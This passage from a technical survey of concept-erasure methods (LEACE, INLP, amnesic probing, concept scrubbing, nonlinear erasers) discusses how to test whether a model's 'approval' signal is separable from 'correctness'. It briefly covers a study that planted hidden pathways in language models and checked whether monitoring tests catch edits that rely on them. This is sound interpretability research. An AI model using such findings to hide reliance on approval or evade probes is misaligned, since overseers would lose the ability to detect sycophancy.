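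The researcher can also erase approval and test whether unrelated concepts remain readable. *MANCE* tests the five facial attributes least correlated with the erased one and the five most correlated. If the least correlated attributes remain readable, the edit is narrow, but it may still have removed correlated information. An eraser that does nothing would pass both checks, so passing them is informative only if the target is no longer readable.

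A positive control erases correctness and then tests for it, to show how far the correctness probe's accuracy can fall with this eraser, probe and sample size. Suppose accuracy falls to 66% after erasing approval. If erasing correctness directly also leaves 66%, the test has detected no surviving correctness signal, although 66% alone would suggest partial survival. If the positive control hardly lowers accuracy, then high accuracy after erasing approval is not evidence that the two concepts are separate.

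### Three separate sets of data

If a researcher fits LEACE and trains an approval probe on the same answers, the probe will perform at chance on those answers. This result proves nothing, because LEACE guarantees it on the fitting data even if the eraser works poorly on new answers. A fully fitted logistic probe gives every answer in the fitting data the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

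The eraser, the probe and the final test each need a separate set of answers. A probe trained on the eraser's fitting data gives every answer the same score, even new ones, so it cannot detect any approval signal that remains in them.

An appendix to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimates how much signal remains in new data, using whitened coordinates in which the variance within each class is about 1 in every direction.

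1. The eraser estimates approval's mean difference from n answers, of which a share p are approved. The error in each coordinate has variance 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)), which equals 1/(np(1 − p)).
2. The eraser deletes the estimated direction. The part of the true difference that remains comes from the estimation error at right angles to that direction, across d − 1 coordinates.
3. The remaining mean difference therefore has a squared length of about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)).

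The residual grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples and is larger when one class is rare. It does not depend on the strength of the original signal, as long as that signal was large compared with the error. If the classes are normally distributed and half of the answers are approved, the formula implies the following AUROCs for a linear probe that uses the exact remaining direction.

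| Numbers per representation | 10,000 fitting answers | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

In the CelebA study, the LEACE erasers were fitted on about 93,000 images, each represented by 768 numbers. For an attribute that a quarter of the faces have, the formula gives 0.56. A trained probe should score lower because it has to estimate the direction from its own data. After erasure, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average on new faces.

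When the correctness and approval labels are correlated, a correctness probe can also use any approval signal that the eraser left in new answers. Correctness then appears to survive erasure better than it did.

New answers can still be too similar to the old ones. If every wrong answer in the dataset follows one of a few prompt templates, both the eraser and the probe may learn the templates' wording. Yu and colleagues guarded against this by training probes on seven types of scenario and testing them on the eighth, rotating through all eight. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English, so that a translation of a training example could not appear in the test.

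### A worked design with 200 rows

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) applied these rules to a small dataset in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*. They studied seven traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 20 questions, which gave 200 rows of activations. In each of five folds, they used 120 rows to fit the eraser, 40 to train a new probe and 40 to test it, keeping all rows for the same question in the same subset.

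The table gives averages over the models and traits. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 0.5. The size of the edit is the mean squared change as a share of the total variance.

| Erasure | Directions deleted | Balanced accuracy | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.893 | 0 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.663 | 0.079 |
| INLP | 1 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Random | 1 | 0.893 | 0.021 |
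| INLP | 20 | 0.669 | 0.551 |
| Random | 20 | 0.891 | 0.439 |

The random controls match the number of deleted directions but not the size of the edit. LEACE changed the representations almost four times as much as deleting one random direction did. Edit size is still an unlikely explanation for the drop in accuracy, because deleting 20 random directions changed the representations much more than LEACE did and left accuracy almost unchanged. One round of INLP also changed them as much as LEACE did but affected accuracy much less.

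Accuracy stayed well above chance after LEACE, probably because of sampling error. The researchers estimated each direction from 120 rows with at least 1,536 numbers each. In a second analysis, they kept the instruction pairs separate so that the probe was tested on new templates. Accuracy was 0.880 before erasure, 0.651 after LEACE and 0.879 after deleting one random direction.

This experiment tests only the erased trait. To adapt it to approval and correctness, a researcher would label every row for both concepts and train two new probes in each fold. The 0.663 in the table would then be the positive control. If erasing approval lowered the correctness probe's score to about that level, that would be the largest loss this design can detect.

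### A worked design with three controls

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, used positive, random and unrelated-concept controls in the same experiment. They measured a model's answers instead of a probe's accuracy, but the logic is the same. When a prompt describes a user as risk-seeking, language models simulating that user also change their choices on unrelated matters such as colour. The researchers erased four directions in the later layers and measured how much of this unwanted shift disappeared. They fitted the directions on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

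The positive control erased the risk persona's own four strongest directions. The unrelated control used directions from personas described as punctual or detail-oriented. For each of the five main models, the researchers also drew 20 random sets of four directions. The table shows the share of the unwanted shift that each erasure removed.

| Erased directions | Five main models | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
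|---|---|---|---|
| Risk persona's own (positive control) | 0.97 to 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random | At most 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated personas | At most 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

On the five main models, the positive control worked and the other two controls had little effect, so a large effect from erasing another set of four directions would be specific to those directions. On Gemma-4-31B, erasing almost any four directions removed most of the shift, so the positive control's perfect score is uninformative. Ren and colleagues excluded that model from their count of interpretable results, using a check they added after seeing its data.

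A random control alone is not enough. In GPT-OSS-20B, erasing random directions had almost no effect on the shift, but erasing the directions of unrelated personas reduced it by 65%. Ren and colleagues attribute this reduction to an overlap between these directions and the ones that matter for the shift.

They also set a limit of 0.10 on how much an erasure could change the answers of a model with an unrelated persona. Gemma-2-27B, one of the five main models, slightly exceeded it at 0.103. When they applied the directions they had fitted on seven-point ratings to two-option choices, the positive control removed only 17% to 43% of the shift on four of the five models. With a positive control this weak, other directions might still be relevant even if erasing them failed to remove the shift.

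### Erasing the concepts in the opposite order

When both concepts are binary, reversing the test by erasing correctness with LEACE and probing for approval does not help show which concept depends on the other. By the sin²θ rule, the share of R² that a retrained least-squares probe keeps depends only on the angle θ between the two whitened covariance vectors. This angle is the same whichever concept is erased, so the proportional loss in R² is also the same.

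Raw scores can still differ. Suppose approval and correctness have a correlation of 0.8, and a layer stores x₁ = B + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and x₂ = A with no noise.

| Concept tested | R² before | R² after erasing the other | Share of R² kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1.00 | 0.13 | 13% | 100% | 64% |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.10 | 13% | 91% | 62% |

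Erasing correctness lowers the approval probe's accuracy by 36 percentage points, while erasing approval lowers the correctness probe's accuracy by 29. This difference arises only because the layer stores correctness with more noise. The proportional loss of R² is the same in both cases, so the difference in accuracy does not show that approval depends more on correctness than the reverse.

Double dissociation requires a separate finding for each order of erasure. With LEACE and two binary concepts, the second finding follows from the first, so the two are not independent evidence. Erasing in the reverse order is still a useful check on the code, because the two proportional losses will be equal on the fitting data unless the analysis contains an error or uses a regularised probe.

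After LEACE, the covariance between the representation and correctness is Pσ_B, and P sends only multiples of σ_A to zero. A retrained linear probe for correctness therefore falls to chance exactly when σ_B is a multiple of σ_A, which means that the two mean differences are parallel, pointing in the same or opposite directions. Estimated mean differences are almost never exactly parallel, so a researcher has to use the positive control and the size of the test set to judge whether a score is at chance.

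The symmetry no longer holds when a concept has more than two values. Suppose the target concept is an answer's topic (medicine, law or cooking) and the second concept is whether the answer is about medicine. Erasing the topic deletes up to two directions and makes the second concept unreadable. Erasing the second concept deletes only one direction, so a probe may still distinguish law from cooking. The harm is one-sided because one label is more detailed than the other.

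Running INLP for several rounds also breaks the symmetry, because it deletes more directions for the concept that takes more rounds to erase. If INLP takes 100 rounds for approval and 20 for correctness in a layer of 768 numbers, deleting the same number of random directions would lower R² by about 13% in the test that erases approval and 3% in the test that erases correctness.

### Reading the outcomes

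The table assumes that approval is no longer linearly readable in new answers and that the positive control worked.

| Correctness after erasing approval | What the result supports | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unharmed | The layer contains linear information about correctness beyond approval's linear trace | A small approval residual helps the probe; accuracy hides a loss of R² |
| Partly harmed | The best linear predictions of the two concepts overlap in these data | Correlated labels in the fitting data; loss of dimensions; harm that any edit of this size would do |
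| At chance | The mean differences are parallel or nearly so | Very strongly correlated labels; too few test answers; INLP deleted too much; a frozen probe could not adapt |
| Harmed, but approval survives the reverse erasure | The erasures removed different numbers of directions, or one concept has more values | Different noise levels or base rates; a comparison of raw accuracy |
| Improved | The probe had relied on approval where approval was misleading | Less overfitting; more rare combinations in the test set; chance |

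Partial harm is the hardest result to interpret, because each rival explanation needs its own comparison. Random and size-matched erasures test for general damage. Refitting the eraser on balanced labels, or separately for each value of correctness, shows how much of the harm came from the correlation. If these checks don't account for all the harm, overlapping directions are the most likely cause of the rest.

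LEACE never raises the R² of a retrained least-squares probe on the fitting data, because sin²θ cannot exceed 1. Any improvement after erasure must therefore come from the test data, the type of probe or the measure, and need not mean that approval had been interfering with the network's representation of correctness.

The mix of answers in the test set can make the probe's AUROC rise after erasure. Suppose that 90% of approved answers and 10% of disapproved answers are correct, and that the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers differ by 1.5 standard deviations within each approval group. The probe's AUROC within each group is then 0.86. For normally distributed scores, a formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives an AUROC after LEACE of only 0.58 for approved correct answers against disapproved incorrect ones, and 0.97 for disapproved correct answers against approved incorrect ones.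 A test set with many disapproved correct answers and approved incorrect ones could therefore show an improvement, even if an ordinary sample of answers showed a loss.

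## Erasing a concept inside a running model and measuring its behaviour

A probe shows what information a layer contains. To find out whether a model uses approval when it answers, a researcher has to erase approval inside the running model and see whether its answers change. Elazar and colleagues introduced this experiment as amnesic probing. It has five steps.

1. Choose a layer and check that a linear probe can read the concept there.
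2. Fit an eraser for the concept on that layer's representations.
3. Run the model up to that layer, apply the eraser, and pass the edited numbers to the next layer.
4. Compare the outputs with those of the unedited model. Elazar and colleagues measured accuracy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far the output probabilities have moved.
5. Repeat the run with random directions, and again with the concept's true labels added back.

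A probe may learn to extract information from a representation in a way the model never does. Amnesic probing instead erases a concept from the representation, runs the rest of the model on the result, and measures how its behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts this method with activation patching, which copies part of the representation of one input into that of another. Patching tests whether that part is enough to produce a behaviour, while erasure tests whether removing it impairs the behaviour.

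### Grammar in BERT

BERT was trained to predict hidden words. In their main experiment, Elazar and colleagues showed it complete sentences, edited the final representation of each word, and checked whether BERT's output layer still identified the word. Before any edit, it identified 94% of words. The researchers erased six properties with INLP.

| Erased property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before erasure (constant guess) | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random deletion |
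|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role, such as subject) | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

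Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by only 4. The result for dependency labels is much harder to interpret. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations, which destroys almost everything, whichever directions are deleted. Deleting 738 random directions left 12.3% accuracy, so the 7.1% left after erasing dependency labels is weak evidence that BERT relies on grammatical roles.

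Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers. In a second set of experiments, they hid the target word, as in BERT's training, and erased each property at one layer at a time. Erasing phrase ends harmed word prediction most at layer 6 of 12. An amnesic result therefore applies only to the layer where the property was erased.

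The errors also fit the erased concept. When the target word was hidden, erasing part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT's noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. A researcher who erased approval could look for a similar pattern, such as less flattery with no increase in arithmetic errors.

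### Adding the labels back

INLP may remove other information along with the target, so Elazar and colleagues added a control. They attached a vector of 32 numbers to each erased representation, with a different vector for each value of the erased property, and then retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. If it doesn't, the eraser also removed information that the added vectors can't replace.

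Restoring the labels raised word prediction accuracy to 97.3% for coarse part of speech and to at least 92.7% for every other property except dependency labels. These figures can exceed the original 94% because the output layer receives extra training and correct labels. The same training and labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure.

For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, more than 20 points below what the treatment gives without erasure. INLP had therefore removed information that BERT needed beyond a word's grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of deleted directions, and a later experiment supports them. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* repeated the control with LEACE, which deleted 41 directions, and accuracy recovered to 96.6%.

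### How much depends on the eraser

Belrose and colleagues reran the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with both INLP and LEACE, editing one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but part of speech could still be predicted better than by a constant guess. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

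The researchers argue that the INLP result is hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP deleted so many dimensions. The original study supports this, since Elazar and colleagues also found the largest loss at layer 11 (41 points) when they subtracted the effect of deleting equally many random directions. The peak at layer 6 therefore probably reflects general damage to the model.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared three erasers in the full procedure, again at BERT's final layer. Word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before erasure. The table shows accuracy after erasure and, in brackets, after deleting the same number of random directions.

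| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine-grained part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Erasing dependency labels reduced performance by 87 points in the original study, which used INLP, and by 7 with LEACE. For coarse part of speech, the drop was 32 points in the original study and 4 with LEACE. Dependency labels seemed to matter most with INLP, but fine-grained part of speech did with LEACE. INLP also gave unstable results. To erase fine-grained part of speech, it deleted 585 directions in the original study and 765 in the repeat, where random deletion did more harm than INLP. The repeated figures come from single runs, but the differences between erasers are far larger than the variation the researchers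 saw when they reran the tests.

Mean projection and LEACE have the same kernel in theory, so a retrained linear probe would do equally well after either edit. But BERT's frozen output layer did 3 to 7 points better after LEACE than after mean projection. So when a model performs worse after erasure, part of the drop can come from the form in which the surviving information reaches the next layer.

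### Concept scrubbing

If a concept is erased at only one layer, later layers can compute it again. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. The procedure fits the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, because an edit at one layer changes the representations in later layers. Erasers fitted on the unedited model could therefore fail.

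1. Fit LEACE on the representations at the current layer.
2. Apply it to those representations.
3. Run the next layer on the edited representations, and return to step 1.

The researchers scrubbed part of speech from Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million words and word fragments and tested the models on as many again. They also ran the procedure with SAL and with random directions. The table gives each model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row gives the loss from predicting words by their overall frequency alone.

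| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Word frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

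Erasing random directions had almost no effect, while erasing part of speech greatly harmed the models' performance. Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They add that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech. In LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits, compared with 1.04 bits for LEACE.

Even the LEACE figures may be too high. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part of speech should not hurt more than losing all context, so some of the damage probably comes from later layers receiving activations they cannot process properly. Part of speech is also a very broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower ones that measure whether behaviour changes in the expected way.

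### What a drop in behaviour can mean

Suppose an assistant judges answers less accurately after a researcher erases the concept of approval. The assistant may have used approval as a clue to correctness. Or it may have relied only on its representation of correctness, which the erasure damaged because the two labels are correlated.

The invented network with separate axes shows how hard these cases are to tell apart. It stores x₁ = B + noise and x₂ = A + noise, where B is correctness, A is approval and their correlation is 0.8. Two models could share this layer, with one judging an answer correct when x₁ is positive and the other when x₂ is positive. Neither model can adapt after the edit. The table shows how often each is right.

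| The model reads | Before erasure | After LEACE fitted on correlated data | After LEACE fitted on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (correctness) | 98% | 66% | 98% |
| x₂ (approval) | 88% | 34% | 50% |

The usual eraser makes both models do much worse, even though the first never used approval. The second model falls below chance because LEACE replaces x₂ with a number that tends to be negative for correct answers. Only the eraser fitted on balanced data leaves the first model unharmed and reduces the second to chance.

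Adding the labels back would not reveal the mistake. If the researcher gives the first model the true approval labels and retrains its output layer, accuracy recovers from 66% to 95%. The output layer can use the labels to undo the offset that LEACE introduced and to help predict correctness. The control would therefore suggest that accuracy fell because the model lacked approval information. Such a control can detect when an eraser has removed unrelated information, but it is much less useful when the damaged concept is strongly correlated with the erased one.

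### Activations that no input produces

A third possible cause of a behavioural drop is that the edited activations are unlike any the model normally receives. Canby, Davies and colleagues illustrate the problem with grammatical number in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). Changing "boy" to "boys" switches a noun from singular to plural, but no English noun corresponds to a representation with its number erased.

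In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues construct a small network in which an edit gives the expected result for the wrong reason. The network computes a score from three hidden units, and a positive score means class A. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. Every natural class A input activates one of the first two units, and class B inputs activate none. Adding the mean difference between the classes to a class B input makes the score positive. For one of the two class B inputs, however, the score comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

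Conversely, an edit can seem harmless in the tested contexts but change behaviour in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move activations from their natural distribution.

Distance alone does not identify the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which edits relied on them. Among edits that produced the expected pronoun, those that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others, and distance to the nearest natural activation identified them with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46.

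A test on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each neuron in those layers to the range of values it takes on natural inputs with the same output, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The test usually identified pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range but the combination of values was unusual.

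In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neuron activity outside the normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a verb-agreement task. That method searched for a direction that changed the answer while avoiding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Liu and Chen studied edits that replace or shift a concept, so these rates may not apply to erasure. Limiting later neurons in the same way could still test whether a drop after LEACE depends on unusual activity.

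### What an unchanged answer can mean

If erasing approval has no effect, the model may not use approval at that layer, or later layers may rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech at one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. With complete sentences, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after erasure in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after erasure in the upper layers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats this recovery as evidence that linear erasure is incomplete, and notes that stronger nonlinear edits may cause more collateral damage.

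For example, suppose that after erasure a number is 2 or −2 for approved answers and 1 or −1 for the others, with both signs equally common. Both class means are zero, so approval is linearly guarded. If the next layer sets negative values to zero, the means become 1 and 0.5, and a linear probe can recover approval. Concept scrubbing would erase this new difference in means, but the model could still use the remaining nonlinear information within a layer, before the next edit.

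Models can also compensate for missing components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on the language model Chinchilla 7B that disabled attention layers, which move information between words. Other attention layers then contributed more, and later layers that normally counteract the signal counteracted it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost effect on the output scores. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of this compensation to individual neurons that normally suppress a component's contribution but suppress it less when the component is missing. Both studies removed parts of a network instead of a concept, but similar compensation could hide a model's reliance on approval.

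An unchanged answer can also mean that the erasure test itself has failed. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In its dataset, the answer depends on only two features: the relation between two swapped terms, such as "dog" and "animal", and whether the context preserves or reverses the inference. For example, "she has a dog" implies "she has an animal", but "she has no animal" implies "she has no dog".

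The researchers erased these features with INLP just before the output layers. In a RoBERTa model with 79.8% accuracy, erasing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and erasing both raised it by 0.3 points. They then erased the correct answer. A probe's accuracy on the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The same erasure lowered a second model's accuracy by 16.5 points.

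Erasing the correct answer serves as a positive control, and this control failed in the first model, so the small effects of erasing the two features are no evidence that the model ignores them. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP deleted too few directions from a large and redundant representation. They also assume that the final classifier is linear, but a linear classifier could hardly still be right 78% of the time after erasure if no linear probe could recover the answer. RoBERTa's standard output head contains a nonlinear layer, which may have used information that INLP left behind. The last INLP probes may also have missed a linear signal.

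The researchers also tried the reverse edit, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes the rest. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the combined features or the correct answer. Random directions gave erratic results, and in some draws as few as three restored the original accuracy. Keeping only the approval directions would show whether they are enough to produce a behaviour, although they could still carry correlated information about correctness.

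### How accurately erasure measures a concept's effect

Canby and colleagues score an intervention on two measures, each from 0 to 1. Completeness is high when a probe's prediction for the target concept matches the edit's intended result, which for erasure means equal probability for every value. Selectivity is high when a probe's prediction for another concept stays the same. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit with zero completeness has zero reliability even if it leaves the other concept unchanged. The researchers trained these probes on separate, unedited data in which the two concepts were independent.

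They tested interventions on the grammatical number of a sentence's subject in BERT and checked for damage to the number of another noun. The table shows the most reliable setting for each method at the final layer.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

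AlterRep and FGSM switch the concept to its opposite value. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the gap between AlterRep's and INLP's results comes from how they use the classifiers' directions. Canby and colleagues conclude that erasure may not be an effective way to study what information a model uses.

The scores do not show how much information about number remained after erasure, because the probes were never trained on edited representations. A frozen probe can make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar input even when the concept is gone, and the researchers think this likely explains the low completeness. But the rest of BERT is frozen too and may make the same mistake. The comparison did not include LEACE. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to newer models but compared only edits that switch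 a concept, so the evidence against erasure still comes from BERT.

A more direct test compares the effect of erasing a concept with the effect of changing it in the text. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated texts from explicit causal models, which specify how each concept influences the others. They could therefore change one concept, update everything that depends on it, and generate a matching text. In one dataset, a language model predicts a disease from a forum post about symptoms. The true effect of a symptom is the difference between the model's predictions for the original post and the matching one. LEACE estimates this effect by erasing the symptom from the model's activations and measuring how the prediction changes.

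The researchers used LEACE only on this dataset because a symptom can be absent, whereas erasing an attribute such as age has no clear meaning. The table shows the average error, where 0 is perfect, and how often each method ranked the effects of two changes correctly.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Posts rewritten by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Best matching method | 0.36 | 0.75 |

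The best matching method searches other generated posts for similar ones in which the symptom has the other value, and compares the model's predictions. LEACE ordered the effects about as well as guessing. Its average covers three models and the other methods' averages cover five, so the comparison is not exact. LEACE did somewhat better at identifying the most important symptoms overall. For one model, two of the three symptoms LEACE ranked highest were among the true top three.

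Two problems may explain the poor estimates. The disease causes the symptoms, so the symptoms are correlated with each other, and erasing one can remove part of the signal for another. Erasure also gives posts with and without a symptom the same average representation, while the true effect compares a post that has the symptom with one that does not. Both problems would also arise with approval and correctness. Comparing matched conversations that differ only in approval, where they are available, would therefore be a better way to measure how much approval changes an assistant's answers.

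## What nonlinear readers recover after linear erasure

After LEACE, approved and disapproved answers have the same average representation but can still differ in other ways. A nonlinear probe or a later layer of the network may be able to use those differences.

### What equal means leave behind

Suppose one number in a layer, x, is 1 or −1 with equal probability for approved answers and 0 for the rest. Its mean is zero in both groups, so approval is already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But its variance is 1 for approved answers and 0 for the rest, and x² takes the same values, so a nonlinear reader can recover approval. A network can compute the same signal, |x|, by adding the outputs of two units that set negative inputs to zero, one receiving x and the other −x.

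A layer can also store a concept as its exclusive-or with another concept. Let approval A and length C be independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the layer store x₁ = C and x₂ = A·C.

| Answer | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, long | 1 | 1 |
| Approved, short | −1 | −1 |
| Not approved, long | 1 | −1 |
| Not approved, short | −1 | 1 |

Both x₁ and x₂ average zero for approved and unapproved answers alike, so LEACE again changes nothing. Neither number alone contains any information about approval. But x₂ equals approval among long answers and the opposite of approval among short ones, so a nonlinear reader can compute approval for every answer from the product x₁x₂.

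Real representations contain nonlinear leftovers as well. They accounted for most of what probes recovered after LEACE from the chest radiographs and celebrity photographs.

### Which classifiers are safe after linear erasure

Researchers often train a second classifier on erased representations, for example to predict professions after erasing gender. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether the labels that such a classifier predicts can reveal the erased concept. They studied log-linear classifiers, which compute weighted sums and convert them into probabilities.

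If no linear classifier can predict gender after erasure, the output of a linear classifier with two labels cannot be used to predict it either. Such a classifier applies a threshold to a weighted sum. Anyone guessing gender from its label can only follow the label, reverse it or ignore it, and the result is still a threshold on a weighted sum. The proof covers a simplified family of classifiers that output one fixed probability on each side of the threshold. A related result uses accuracy. If the two genders are equally common and no linear classifier beats guessing by more than ε, the rates at which the two-label classifier assigns its labels differ between the genders by at most 4ε in total, however unbalanced the genders are within each profession.

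The argument fails with more than two labels. In the exclusive-or example, a four-label classifier with the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) chooses the label with the highest score, which identifies the quadrant of the point (x₁, x₂). Two of the four quadrants contain the approved answers, so a second linear classifier that receives only the label can recover approval perfectly. The four scores are still linearly guarded because they are weighted sums of guarded numbers, but choosing the largest one reveals approval.

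A linearly erased concept can still influence which word a language model predicts, because the model's output layer chooses among thousands of words. This matters for amnesic probing at the final layer, where earlier work had assumed that a linear output layer could not recover a linearly erased concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether classifiers' outputs could reveal gender after R-LACE had erased it from BERT's representations of biographies. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished between two professions revealed little. The researchers then trained pairs of classifiers together, so that the first would produce whatever labels helped the second predict gender. With four to eight labels, the pairs recovered almost all the gender information. These labels no longer stood for professions, so the result shows how much a multiclass layer can extract when it is trained to reveal gender.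 A layer trained for another purpose may extract much less.

### Kernel methods protect against one kind of reader

Adding x² to the representation would make approval linearly readable in the spread example, and adding x₁x₂ would do so in the exclusive-or example. Kernel methods extend this idea to many added features. A kernel measures the similarity between two representations as the dot product of two longer lists of features, such as all their squares and products. A linear eraser applied to those features can remove some nonlinear traces of a concept.

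*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) adapted R-LACE in this way to erase gender from word embeddings. The method deletes one direction in the kernel's feature space, then trains a small network to convert the result back into an ordinary representation. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers that used the same kernel as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%.

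The protection did not transfer to other classifiers. Polynomial classifiers with different settings from the eraser's still reached 98% accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Each kernel and setting corresponds to a different set of features, so removing a direction from one set can leave the concept readable in another. In a test of approval, if one nonlinear probe performs at chance, that is therefore only weak evidence that approval is gone.

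### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that tries to make the groups' full distributions match. It searches for an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the groups' average features under a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. The researcher chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps. LEOPARD works better after LEACE has removed the difference in means, because the distribution-matching step handles strong linear signals poorly.

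Keeping 150 dimensions of BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%. Always guessing the same gender scores 53.5%. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 50 dimensions reduced both accuracies to 54.1%.

The edit does a lot of damage because it is a linear projection, which can remove a nonlinear trace only by deleting whole directions. If a researcher erased approval this way and deleted 618 of 768 dimensions, the number of deleted dimensions alone could explain most of the damage to correctness, because deleting that many random directions in whitened coordinates would remove on average 80% of the R² for any concept.

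The criterion also does not determine which information survives. In the exclusive-or example, deleting either number makes the distributions match. Deleting x₂ keeps length, while deleting x₁ removes length and keeps x₂. Any part of the network that receives length from elsewhere can then combine it with x₂ to recover approval.

### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a nonlinear eraser, Obliviator, which trains a network to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures covariance between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the label. With suitable kernels, it is zero only when the representation and label are statistically independent. LEACE removes only the covariance between the label and the representation's coordinates.

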